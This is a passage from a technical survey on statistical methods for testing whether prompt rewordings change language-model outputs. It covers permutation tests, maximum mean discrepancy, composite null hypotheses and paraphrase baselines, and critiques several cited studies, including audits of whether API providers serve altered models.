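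Rane's measure subtracts only the reference configuration's baseline, because each new configuration ran just once. It equals the excess plus half the difference between the new configuration's internal disagreement and the reference's. The measure works if the change leaves the amount of randomness about the same, but it would give the misleading −0.08 in the 0.7-to-0.9 example. Prompt testers can avoid this by running the perturbed prompt repeatedly too.

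### Keeping the two groups comparable

The excess measures any difference between the two groups of runs, whether or not the perturbation caused it. For example, the difference could arise because the groups were run at different times. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed daily and weekly patterns with a total range of 0.139. These patterns accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-run averages.

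Unlucky timing could therefore make a harmless edit appear to cause a fall of 14 points. On a yes-or-no question, that fall would give an excess of about 0.02. It is unclear how common such cycles are. Tschisgale and Wulff tested one question on one model and did not establish the cause. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports fairly stable average results from GPT-4.1 over five days that included a weekend. Random ordering, already recommended as a safeguard against changes in server load, also reduces this risk without requiring extra runs. It works best when requests are run in pairs, one original and one perturbed, with the order randomized within each pair, because slow changes then affect both groups almost equally.

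Both groups also need the same settings, including temperature, model version, length limit, tools and scorer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 at a temperature of 1, its probability rises to about 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5. Running the perturbed prompt at the lower temperature by mistake would therefore produce an excess of about 0.02 even if the perturbation had no effect.

Finally, testers should measure the baseline and the perturbation on the same prompts, because some questions produce far more disagreement than others. Two runs of a question with a "yes" probability of 0.95 disagree 9.5% of the time, compared with 42% at 0.7. A tester who measured the baseline on the first question and an ineffective perturbation on the second would wrongly attribute about 33 percentage points of disagreement to the perturbation. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) applies the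 same principle to models that control robots. It compares the effects of rewording, altered images and random sampling at the same moments of the same episodes, because separate episodes would have put the robots in different situations.

A baseline from one model may not suit another either. Yang and colleagues ran two sizes of Llama 3.1 ten times per prompt on 100 medical cases at temperature 0.7. On one of three triage questions, swapping the patient's gender shifted the answer distributions of both models by nearly the same amount (0.0201 and 0.0192 on a scale from 0 to 1). However, the divergence expected from resampling alone was less than half as large for the 70-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the shift was distinguishable from sampling noise only in the larger model.

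### When almost every output is unique

In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (January 2026), Nicholson compared repeated runs of identical prompts with runs of reworded ones, using gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's hosted service and llama3.1-8b on a local machine. The prompts covered five kinds of task, including summaries, advice and translation. One set had 20 prompts of each kind, each run 30 times, and a smaller set had 5 of each kind, each run 20 times. Nicholson reworded the prompts by hand, using synonyms and other small changes, and ran both versions at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

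The main measure was the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of runs. For gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0, this fraction was 0.24 for exact repeats and 0.57 for reworded prompts. At temperature 0.7, the fractions were 0.987 and 1.000. Nearly every output was unique even without rewording, so exact matching could no longer separate the two conditions.

The excess has the same limitation if it counts only exact matches. Suppose the original prompt has 1,000 equally likely outputs and a perturbation replaces them all with 1,000 different ones. Two runs of the same prompt disagree 99.9% of the time, and runs of different prompts always disagree, so the excess is only 0.001. A graded measure remains somewhat sensitive to such changes. Nicholson also calculated the average word overlap between outputs using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two outputs share divided by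 the number that appear in either. At temperature 0.7, the overlap was 0.518 for exact repeats and 0.440 for reworded prompts, compared with 0.893 and 0.632 at temperature 0. Nicholson acknowledges that word overlap still counts a harmless paraphrase as a difference.

The fraction of distinct outputs doesn't measure how often two runs disagree, although Nicholson interprets 0.24 as a different output about a quarter of the time. In 30 runs, a fraction of 0.24 means about seven distinct outputs. If 24 runs gave the same text and the other six each gave a unique text, two random runs would disagree 37% of the time. If the seven texts were about equally common, two random runs would disagree 89% of the time. The fraction also depends on the number of runs, since a model that always gives the same output scores 0.033 with 30 runs and 0.05 with 20.

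The study therefore provides good evidence that exact matching stops being useful at ordinary temperatures, but weaker evidence about the effect of rewording. Both fractions measure variety within a condition and don't compare original outputs with reworded ones. Nicholson also does not state whether each prompt had one altered version or several. If there was only one, the rise from 0.24 to 0.57 would mean that the new wording produced more varied outputs, but if there were several, the rise could also come from differences between the versions.

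### Reruns and rewordings of shopping questions

*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, May 2026) compared outputs across wordings. The researchers asked AI models with web search to recommend products and services, in questions such as "best CRM" (customer-management software), and measured the Jaccard similarity between the sets of brands recommended. Two other language models extracted the brands from each answer, and a brand counted only if both identified it as a recommendation.

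For the same-prompt baseline, the researchers ran 50 prompts 30 times each within a day on gpt-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at low and high reasoning effort. The average overlap between two runs ranged from 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and effort. For the rewordings, they took about 20 other base prompts, wrote about five variants of each, and ran each variant 20 times on three of the four model settings. Cosmetic changes, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM", gave an average overlap of 0.288 (95% confidence interval 0.215 to 0.361).

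An overlap of 0.288 after rewording is a disagreement of 0.712, but reruns of one prompt already disagree by 0.39 to 0.50, which is more than half of that. Subtracting this baseline leaves roughly 0.21 to 0.32 to attribute to rewording, assuming the baseline prompts are as variable as the reworded ones.

That assumption is the main weakness of the comparison, because the two figures come from different prompts. If the 20 base prompts concerned markets with many similar brands, their reruns might overlap less than those of the 50 baseline prompts. But their rerun overlap would have to be about 0.29 to explain the whole gap, which is far below the average for any model setting in the baseline. The unequal number of repeats matters less, because averaging over pairs from 20 runs instead of 30 adds noise but doesn't change the expected value. The researchers could have checked the assumption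 with their existing data, since 20 runs of each wording are enough to calculate a baseline on the same prompts.

Another of their results is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. For gpt-5.4-mini, low-effort runs overlapped with high-effort runs by 0.59, more than low-effort runs overlapped with each other (0.50) or high-effort runs did (0.54). This implies an excess of −0.07. The excess for Jaccard similarity cannot fall below about −0.02 when all three averages use every pair from the same 30 runs per setting, so the published averages probably do not all do so.

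All four authors work at the company Unusual, and they use the results to argue against other companies' products for tracking how often AI models mention a brand, so their employer may benefit from the conclusion. The gap between reruns and rewordings is large enough that it probably reflects a real effect of wording in this setting, but an independent repeat with the baseline and the rewordings on the same prompts would estimate its size more reliably.

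## Testing whether the output distribution has changed

An estimate of excess disagreement can be above zero by chance even if the perturbation does nothing. A *permutation test* measures how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. It shuffles the labels "original" and "perturbed" among the outputs many times and recalculates the difference after each shuffle.

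### Shuffling the labels

In an invented example, a tester runs each prompt four times and counts the words in every answer. The original prompt gives answers of 41, 44, 46 and 49 words, an average of 45. The perturbed prompt gives answers of 48, 52, 55 and 57 words, an average of 53, so the observed difference between the averages is 8 words.

If the perturbation has no effect, all eight answers come from the same distribution and the labels are arbitrary. There are 70 ways to choose which four answers get the label "original". Only four of these give a difference of at least 8 words in either direction: the actual labelling, the one that swaps the answers of 48 and 49 words, and each of these with the two labels exchanged. The p-value is 4/70, or about 0.057, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

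The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. With four runs of each prompt, there are 70 possible labellings, so even two groups that don't overlap at all give a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029. With three runs of each, there are only 20 labellings, so the p-value is never below 0.10 and the test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level.

Even ten runs of each prompt give 184,756 possible labellings, so testers usually try a random sample of them. If c of B random shuffles give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B). Adding 1 to both c and B counts the actual labelling and prevents a p-value of zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

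The test works with any measure of difference, including excess disagreement, and with any output distribution. It assumes that the outputs are *exchangeable* when the perturbation has no effect, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Updating the model between the two batches would violate this assumption. If the tester sent the requests in pairs, one original and one perturbed, the tester should shuffle labels only within each pair.

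The tester must shuffle whole outputs instead of the similarity scores between them. With 100 runs of each prompt, there are 4,950 pairs of original runs and 10,000 mixed pairs. Shuffling these 14,950 scores treats them as independent, but they come from only 200 outputs, and one odd original output affects 199 of them. Suppose both prompts give "yes" with probability 0.7. By chance alone, the disagreement rates of the two kinds of pair would typically differ by about 0.026, but shuffling the scores would give an estimate of about 0.009. At a significance level of 0.05, the tester would then report an effect in roughly half of tests of a perturbation that has none. Shuffling the outputs and recalculating every similarity preserves the dependence between scores.

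### Yes-or-no answers and other simple measures

For a yes-or-no question, *Fisher's exact test* gives the permutation p-value without random shuffles. It fixes the total number of "yes" answers and counts every way of dividing them between the two groups. In the earlier example, 7 of the ten original runs and 9 of the ten perturbed runs produced "yes". A random relabelling divides the four "no" answers at least as unevenly as the observed three and one about 58% of the time, so the difference is not evidence of an effect. For 70 and 55 "yes" answers out of 100 each, the p-value is about 0.04, compared with 0.03 by the normal approximation.

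Other outcomes are single numbers, such as an answer's length or how positive its tone is. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares their whole distributions, so it can detect a change in spread as well as a change in the average. Its statistic is the largest gap, across all values, between the share of original outputs at or below a value and the share of perturbed outputs at or below it. In the word-count example, three of the four original answers have 46 words or fewer but none of the perturbed ones do, so the statistic is 0.75.

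In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used this test on features such as sentiment and vocabulary variety to detect when a provider has changed a model. They found that such simple features can distinguish one language model from another. They combined the results for several features using Fisher's method, which is unrelated to Fisher's exact test. The method assumes that the individual tests are independent, but tests on features of the same text seldom are. A tester can avoid this assumption by adding up the statistics for all the features and running one permutation test on the total.

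### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

For free text, Rauba and colleagues propose a four-step method called *distribution-based perturbation analysis*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

1. Run the original prompt k times and the perturbed prompt k times.
2. Convert each output into an embedding and measure the similarity between pairs of outputs by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. One set of scores, P₀, covers the k(k − 1)/2 pairs of original outputs. The other, P₁, covers the k² mixed pairs.
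3. Measure how far apart the two sets of scores are. The result, ω, is the effect size.
4. Pool the 2k outputs, relabel them at random, recalculate ω each time, and find the permutation p-value.

For the third step, the researchers mainly use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If M is the average of the two distributions P₀ and P₁, the divergence is

JSD(P₀, P₁) = ½ KL(P₀, M) + ½ KL(P₁, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ).

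The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and reaches ln 2, or about 0.69, if they do not overlap. For example, if half of the original pairs but a quarter of the mixed pairs count as "very similar", the divergence is about 0.034.

Estimating how ω varies by chance takes much less computation if the tester shuffles existing outputs instead of generating new ones. The p-value is valid whatever measure of similarity the tester picks, but the test can detect only changes that affect the similarity scores. As Rauba and colleagues acknowledge, a non-significant result therefore does not establish that the output distributions are the same.

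### The persona experiment

To demonstrate the method, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question with and without a preceding instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles to change them. The models are old (GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-2 from 2019), so the results illustrate the method better than they describe current systems. The table gives the effect sizes for three of the models, with p-value thresholds for the significant effects.

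| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Comedian | 0.32 (p < 0.001) | 0.24 | 0.36 (p < 0.001) |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26 (p < 0.05) | 0.31 (p < 0.01) |
| Reviewer for the NeurIPS conference | 0.28 (p < 0.01) | 0.28 (p < 0.05) | 0.30 (p < 0.01) |
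| Child | 0.27 | 0.33 (p < 0.01) | 0.19 |

For GPT-4, only the comedian and conference reviewer roles had significant effects. The evidence is mixed for the researchers' conclusion that the two larger models followed the expected pattern and the seven smaller ones were less robust. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, fits the expected pattern better than GPT-4, since three of the four non-medical roles and none of the medical ones had significant effects. For two other small models, Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt, no role had a significant effect.

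Many of the non-significant effect sizes are close to 0.2. They are not evidence of small real shifts, because the divergence between two finite samples is almost always above zero, even when both come from the same distribution. If two identical fair coins give 4 and 6 heads in ten tosses each, the divergence is 0.02. Sorting similarity scores into many narrow ranges leaves few scores in each range, which makes the chance mismatch larger. In another experiment by the same researchers, with longer prompts, the sixteen effects at 800 and 900 tokens ranged from 0.17 to 0.25, and none was significant.

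The p-value accounts for this floor because the shuffled outputs produce it too, but the raw effect size does not. A tester could report the average ω from the shuffles next to the observed value. An observed ω of 0.25 means little if the shuffles average 0.22, but more if they average 0.05.

### A change that the statistic misses

The method compares similarity within the original group with similarity across the two groups, but leaves out similarity within the perturbed group. As a result, it can miss some changes in the output distribution. This is easiest to see when similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise.

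Suppose the original prompt gives "yes" half the time and the perturbed prompt always gives "yes". Two original runs agree with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. An original run and a perturbed run also agree with probability 0.5, because they agree only when the original run gives "yes". In both sets, half the scores are 1 and half are 0, so the true divergence is zero even though the probability of "yes" has risen by 50 percentage points. Excess disagreement also includes the disagreement between perturbed runs, which is 0 here, so it equals 0.5 − (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

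More generally, if the probability of "yes" is p for the original prompt and q for the perturbed one, the two agreement rates differ by

[p² + (1 − p)²] − [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (p − q)(2p − 1).

The second factor is zero at p = 0.5, so the statistic misses every change from an evenly split answer. It also responds weakly when p is close to 0.5. A rise from 0.55 to 0.95 moves the agreement rate by only 4 points, while the reverse change moves it by 36. The result therefore depends heavily on which prompt the tester calls the original.

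More runs do not solve the problem. In the example of 0.5 against 1, the observed share of original "yes" answers varies a little around one half, which makes the permutation test reject the null hypothesis about a fifth of the time, by an approximate calculation, roughly regardless of the number of runs. With 100 runs of each prompt, Fisher's exact test would detect the change almost every time.

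The same thing can happen with embeddings if a perturbation makes the model always give one of the answers it already gave some of the time. For example, a model might refuse a request half the time, but always refuse it after a rewording.

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) applies the Jensen–Shannon divergence directly to the probabilities of the answers instead of to similarity scores. The divergence is 0.22 when the answers change from an even split between "yes" and "no" to always "yes". However, this approach needs a short list of possible answers.

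For longer texts, a companion method from *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) avoids the blind spot. It replaces single tokens in a prompt and measures the effect by *energy distance*, which is twice the excess disagreement calculated from distances between outputs.

The persona results also depended on the choice of measure. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the experiment, the Jensen–Shannon divergence found significant effects for two of the eight roles, while each of three versions of energy distance found them for all eight. The researchers describe the significance decisions as fairly consistent across measures, but the two kinds of measure disagreed on the medical roles. The energy distances for those roles were much smaller than for the comedian or the child (0.01, compared with 0.11 and 0.14, in the version based on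 cosine similarity). Most likely, "Act as a doctor" did change the answers slightly, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence was too insensitive to detect it.

Changing the embedding model had a similar effect. Three of the eight roles produced a significant change with OpenAI's ada-002, which the researchers used for most experiments, but all eight did with each of three other embedding models. A tester who reports "no significant change" should therefore name both the measure and the embedding model.

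### Maximum mean discrepancy

A more general test that includes the missing term is *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which Gretton and colleagues set out in 2012. It starts from a *kernel*, a function k(y, y′) that scores the similarity of two outputs. If y and y′ are independent outputs from the original prompt and z and z′ are independent outputs from the perturbed one, then

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

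where E means the average over the output distributions. (Many texts call this quantity the squared MMD.) The tester estimates each average from the sampled pairs, leaving out pairs of an output with itself, and gets a p-value by shuffling whole outputs.

With a kernel that is 1 for identical outputs and 0 otherwise, MMD equals Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², which is twice the excess disagreement. When the output changes from "yes" half the time to "yes" every time, MMD is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

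The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes several options. A kernel that compares only whether answers are correct will detect only a change in accuracy. The exact-match kernel is *universal*, meaning that its MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough runs it will detect any change. But it has little power when almost every output is unique. A universal kernel that compares all the substrings of two texts does better on long outputs but takes a lot of computation.

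Gao and colleagues mainly use the *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token. It is fast and takes partial matches between texts into account, but it detects only changes in how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a model advises "increase insulin" half the time and "reduce salt" half the time, and a perturbation changes this to an even mixture of "increase salt" and "reduce insulin". If each word is one token, every word is as common in its position as before, so the MMD is exactly zero even though all the advice has changed.

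The Hamming kernel can also exaggerate trivial changes. If a perturbation makes the model begin its answers with "Sure", every later token shifts by one position, and few will match the token at the same position in the original text, even if the rest of the answer is the same.

### Testing which model a company is serving

Gao and colleagues developed their test for a different purpose, which was to check whether a company selling access to an openly released model has altered it without telling customers. For instance, a company may *quantize* the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision, to save money. The test compares outputs from the company's service with outputs from the published model.

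To measure power, the researchers ran the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short Wikipedia passage, and took an average of ten outputs of at most 50 tokens per prompt from each version of the model. At a significance level of 0.05, the test with the Hamming kernel had a median power of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration. The exact-match and all-substrings kernels needed more outputs for most of the alterations.

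The table shows large differences in detection rates between models, which the median does not reflect. The watermark in the second column biases the choice of tokens. The last column gives the false-positive rate when the test compared the unaltered model with itself.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit version | 8-bit version | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
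| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

For Gemma 2 9B, the test flagged the 8-bit version no more often than it flagged an unchanged model. Someone testing prompts should expect similar variation, because power depends on both how much the model's outputs vary and how much the perturbation changes them.

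The researchers then tested 31 commercial services, each offering one of four Llama models, that nine companies ran in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them. Some differed from the published model as much as a different model would. For one company's Llama 3 8B, the estimated MMD from the published version was 0.03, the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which was among the nine companies and passed every test.

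A large MMD does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between versions. Some pairs of versions had similar accuracy but a large MMD because the two failed in different ways.

### Adapting the test to compare prompts

To turn this into a robustness test, the tester keeps the model fixed and varies the prompt. Suppose there are 25 questions, each with an original and a perturbed wording, and the tester runs each wording ten times under the same settings. The original test sets the kernel to zero for outputs that answer different prompts. Here, the tester sets it to zero for outputs that answer different questions, so the test compares the two wordings of each question only with each other. The overall MMD is proportional to the average of the per-question values, so opposite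 changes on two questions don't cancel out.

The tester should shuffle labels separately within each question so that every question keeps ten outputs under each label. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same shuffling in a related test. A significant overall result means that the output distribution changed for at least one question. The values for individual questions suggest where it changed, but they are noisy because each comes from only 20 outputs.

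A tester who plans to try many perturbations can use an alternative to shuffling. Gao and colleagues drew pairs of samples from a large stock of the unaltered model's outputs and recorded how much the two samples in each pair differed. Similarly, a prompt tester could run the original prompts many times, use these runs to estimate how MMD varies by chance, and reuse the estimate for every perturbation. This requires the service to stay the same throughout.

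Another option needs only one run of each perturbed prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one output per prompt from the service under test and several from a reference model, scores them all, and finds where the single output ranks among the others. If the two models are the same, the ranks collected across all prompts should be evenly spread. To compare wordings, the tester would rank the output from each perturbed prompt among many outputs from its original prompt.

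This method can miss opposite changes because they can cancel out. If a perturbation moves outputs towards higher ranks on half the questions and lower ranks on the rest, the combined ranks may still be evenly spread. The published test also scores outputs using the reference model's token probabilities, which many hosted services do not provide.

### One space in the system message

Wang and colleagues tested how sensitive these methods are to changes in the prompt. Using five small open models, they varied only the system message, the hidden instruction that precedes a user's request. The three versions were a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. They compared the outputs for each version with those produced without a system message.

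The test from Gao and colleagues rejected in 10 of the 15 comparisons, including three of the five with a single space. The rank-based test rejected in 8. Wang and colleagues count all of these rejections as false positives because they want to know whether the model is the same. A robustness tester wants to know whether the output distribution changed, and for that purpose most of the rejections are probably correct, although the change may be trivial.

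Wang and colleagues also tried a test that ignores wording. They gave each model several software tools that could do the same job, such as three that create calendar entries, and recorded which one it chose. Their kernel is 1 if two runs of the same task choose the same tool and 0 otherwise. This test rejected the null hypothesis in only 1 of the 15 comparisons.

The two tests also used different prompts and numbers of runs, so the kernel alone does not explain the difference. Still, the tool test was sensitive enough to distinguish all 630 pairs formed from 36 different models, using 20 tasks and 50 runs per task. This suggests that the system messages changed the models' wording much more than their choice of tools, and a tester who cares about actions would get a more useful answer from the tool test.

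The same study measured how the detection rate depends on the way a tester divides requests between tasks and repeated runs. With 100 requests per model, the statistic distinguished 92% of the pairs when there were 10 tasks with 10 runs each, but only 66% when there were 20 tasks with 5 runs each. With 5 runs per task, going from 20 tasks to 60 raised the rate only to 69%. So a tester who uses this statistic should probably run each prompt at least ten times before adding more prompts. These figures are for differences between models, and perturbing a prompt will often have a smaller effect.

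### Weak effects and different hosts

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, applied the Hamming test to quantized versions of smaller models and found power far below the median of 77.4%. It was always below 20% and usually close to the false-positive rate of 5%. This is less surprising given the earlier table, where the test also barely detected the 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

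Power was higher for the 70-billion-parameter models, but it fell to about the false-positive rate when only 20% of the outputs came from the quantized version and the rest from the original. Such mixtures are hard to detect because MMD depends on squared differences in probability. If a share m of the outputs comes from a different distribution, every difference is multiplied by m and MMD by m², so at 20% only 4% of the full MMD remains. A perturbation that triggers a new behaviour in one run out of five is equally hard to detect with this kernel. If the tester knows which behaviour to look for, counting how often it occurs and using Fisher's exact test may work much better.

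Cai and colleagues also warn that the test can reject when the model is the same but the software running it differs. Even for a reputable provider, the MMD between two copies of one model could be quite large. When they used greedy decoding on 100 queries, the outputs from hosted services never exactly matched those they got by running the same models on their own machines.

Software differences should not affect a comparison between original and perturbed prompts if one host handles both. But an intermediary such as OpenRouter may send requests for the same model to different companies. Wang and colleagues checked 75 of the services available through OpenRouter and found that 44% processed a different number of prompt tokens than the model's official format would produce, in some cases because the company had added a hidden system message. If the original prompts went mostly to one of these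 companies and the perturbed prompts to another, the test could detect a difference between the companies that the tester would attribute to the perturbation. Using one host for all requests prevents this. A tester who can't do that can instead record which company handled each request and shuffle labels only among outputs from the same company.

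## Telling a specific effect from the effect of any rewording

Almost any edit shifts the output distribution at least slightly, so with enough runs, the tests in the previous section will flag almost any edit. To show that a model responds to a patient's gender and not just to changed words, a tester needs the rewording baseline, which is how far harmless rewordings move the answers.

### Why exact equality is too strict

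The test from Rauba and colleagues, like the others described so far, has the null hypothesis that the two prompts have exactly the same output distribution. For the two questions about R. A. Fisher, with "yes" rates of about 0.870 and 0.948, the normal approximation implies that a test at the 0.05 level would detect the difference 27% of the time with 50 runs of each question, 78% with 200 and 99% with 500. Whether a tester calls the model robust or fragile to this edit would therefore depend largely on the number of runs.

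The edit may have changed more than the two dots, since the caption in the paper by Acharyya and colleagues gives the second question a longer ending. A later experiment used that ending throughout, and by one estimate, the "yes" rates across its rewordings ranged from 0.898 to 1. That range includes 0.948 but not 0.870. This is some evidence that the caption is right and that the extra words caused part of the gap, but it isn't conclusive because the two experiments may have used different settings.

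### A null hypothesis that allows for rewording

Acharyya and colleagues replace the single null value with a set of values. Their *composite null hypothesis* is that a harmless rewording of the original prompt could produce the same "yes" rate as the test prompt. The test has four steps.

1. Write a set of prompts that mean the same as the original, and draw m of them at random.
2. Run each of these r times and record its share of "yes" answers.
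3. Run the test prompt r times and record its share too.
4. Find the rewording whose share is closest to the test prompt's, and reject the null hypothesis only if the distance is more than a threshold ε.

In an invented example, the original question has a "yes" rate of 0.87, and five rewordings have rates of 0.82, 0.85, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94. With ε = 0.05, a test prompt at 0.93 passes because it is 0.01 from the nearest rewording, although it is 0.06 from the original. A test prompt at 0.70 fails because it is 0.12 from the nearest rewording.

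The threshold has to allow for gaps between the sampled rewordings. Suppose the rates of harmless rewordings are spread evenly over a range 20 points wide, and ignore sampling noise. If the test prompt is harmless but its rate is at the edge of this range, each sampled rewording has a probability of 0.25 of falling within 5 points of it. The probability that none of the m rewordings does so is 0.75ᵐ, which first drops below 0.05 at m = 11. With a threshold of 2 points instead of 5, the tester needs 29 rewordings.

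The result also depends on which rewordings the tester judges harmless. Only the nearest rewording matters, so one poorly chosen rewording can hide an effect. If the list above also included a prompt with a rate of 0.68, the test prompt at 0.70 would pass.

To try the method on the Fisher question, the researchers reworded it by varying his title, the spelling of his name, the verb and the job description ("statistician" or "biostatistician"). The test rejected far less often than an ordinary one when only the dots in "R.A." changed, and it still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". A change to "geneticist", which is closer in meaning to "statistician", was harder to detect.

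### Dividing the budget between rewordings and runs

With a fixed number of runs, more rewordings mean fewer runs of each. A tester with 10,000 runs could use 10 rewordings with 1,000 runs each, which gives each "yes" rate a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Using 100 rewordings with 100 runs each raises that maximum to 5 points. The second plan covers the range more densely, but one of its 100 noisy estimates is likely to land near the test prompt's rate by chance, and the test then misses a real effect.

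In a pilot study, Acharyya and colleagues run 20 rewordings 50 times each to estimate the range. They then choose the number of rewordings (m), the number of runs of each (r) and the threshold (ε) to maximize average power while limiting false positives. Their theory requires r to grow faster than m², so doubling the number of rewordings takes more than eight times as many runs in total. In one example with a cap of 5 million runs, they chose 26 rewordings, 192,307 runs of each and a threshold of 8.5 points. The smallest cap that met their limit of 10% false positives was 2 million runs.

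Even those budgets may not guarantee the limit. The theorem's allowance for sampling error is 2m/√r, which is about 0.12 in the 5-million-run example and alone exceeds 10%. The printed algorithm uses 2m/r, which is far smaller. The problem may be minor in practice, since these are worst-case bounds and the researchers' simulations show that they are often loose. Generating all the responses for the experiment (over 20 million) cost about $200 with a small model, but would cost far more with a large hosted model.

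The method also assumes that the rewordings' "yes" rates are spread evenly over their range, which was not true of the Fisher rewordings, and it works only for binary answers. The researchers show that free text has the same problem. When they asked a small Gemma model to describe why Fisher was a great statistician, an energy-distance test rejected too often after they added the dots. They leave a composite test for such outputs to future work.

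Ranking the prompts by their "yes" rates avoids the even-spread assumption. If the test prompt is just another harmless rewording, drawn in the same way as 39 others and run equally often, it has a 2 in 40 chance of ranking first or last. Rejecting that hypothesis only when the test prompt ranks first or last gives a false-positive rate of at most 5%, whatever the number of runs. The same method works for any output that the tester can reduce to one number, such as its length. Its weakness is limited power, because one unusual rewording on the same side can again hide an effect.

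### Comparing an edit with a rewording of the same size

Yang and colleagues address a problem in causal inference. Changing a patient's gender in a prompt requires changing words, and a model may react to the words themselves. Every edit is therefore a compound treatment, which combines the factor of interest with incidental changes in the text. To account for this, the researchers apply the targeted edit and a harmless paraphrase to the same prompts, then test whether the targeted edit changes the answers more.

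The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the targeted edit does. When the researchers paraphrased medical cases, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about self-care at home in 6% of cases if 5% of the tokens changed, and in 14% if 60% changed. They therefore had GPT-5.2 write a separate paraphrase for each edit, with up to 50 attempts to match the share of changed tokens. For example, for a gender swap that changed one token, the paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

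On the MedQA exam questions mentioned earlier, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after gender swaps and 14.1% after paraphrases. The published p-value of 0.27 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference, so the 95% interval for the gender-specific excess runs from about −1.8 to 3.4 points. The result therefore doesn't rule out a modest effect. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases, a significant difference (p = 0.04).

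The 100 medical cases mentioned earlier come from MedPerturb, a study of how changes to patient descriptions affect medical advice. The researchers repeated part of it with the same two sizes of Llama 3.1 and three yes-or-no triage questions. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language, and adding expressive language such as exclamations. Combining the two models, three questions and four edits with five measures of change gave 120 tests. To count as significant, a test needed a p-value of about 0.004 or lower, which is 0.05 divided by the 12 tests in its group.

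Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all for expressive language on the 8-billion-parameter model and none for gender. At the significance threshold used, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 false positives in 120 tests, so the effect of expressive language is probably real. But the five significant tests are different measures of the same answers to only two of the triage questions, so they are not five separate findings.

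A second baseline, which only adds a sentence about a family member coming to the appointment, shows how much the length of the edit matters. On the self-care question, expressive language changed the larger model's answers in 10 percentage points more cases than this sentence did, but in only 2 points more than the length-matched paraphrases. The matching was imperfect for the longest edits. Among edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a point of the target, and the rest changed too little. The paraphrase baseline is therefore somewhat too easy to exceed for the two style edits, though 98% of the paraphrases for the gender edits were within tolerance.

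A control should match the perturbation in more than length. For questions about a document, *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) uses separate controls for paraphrasing the key evidence, inserting unrelated paragraphs of matched length, deleting the evidence, and editing it to support a different answer. A tester who adds a paragraph to a prompt should compare its effect with that of an irrelevant paragraph, since a paraphrase would not show the effect of extra text.

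### Effects that exceed sampling noise but not rewording

Yang and colleagues also compared the MedPerturb edits with the same-prompt baseline, using the ten runs per prompt described earlier and shuffling labels within each case. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling would. Only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The other 12 included two gender swaps on the larger model and all six combinations with uncertain language.

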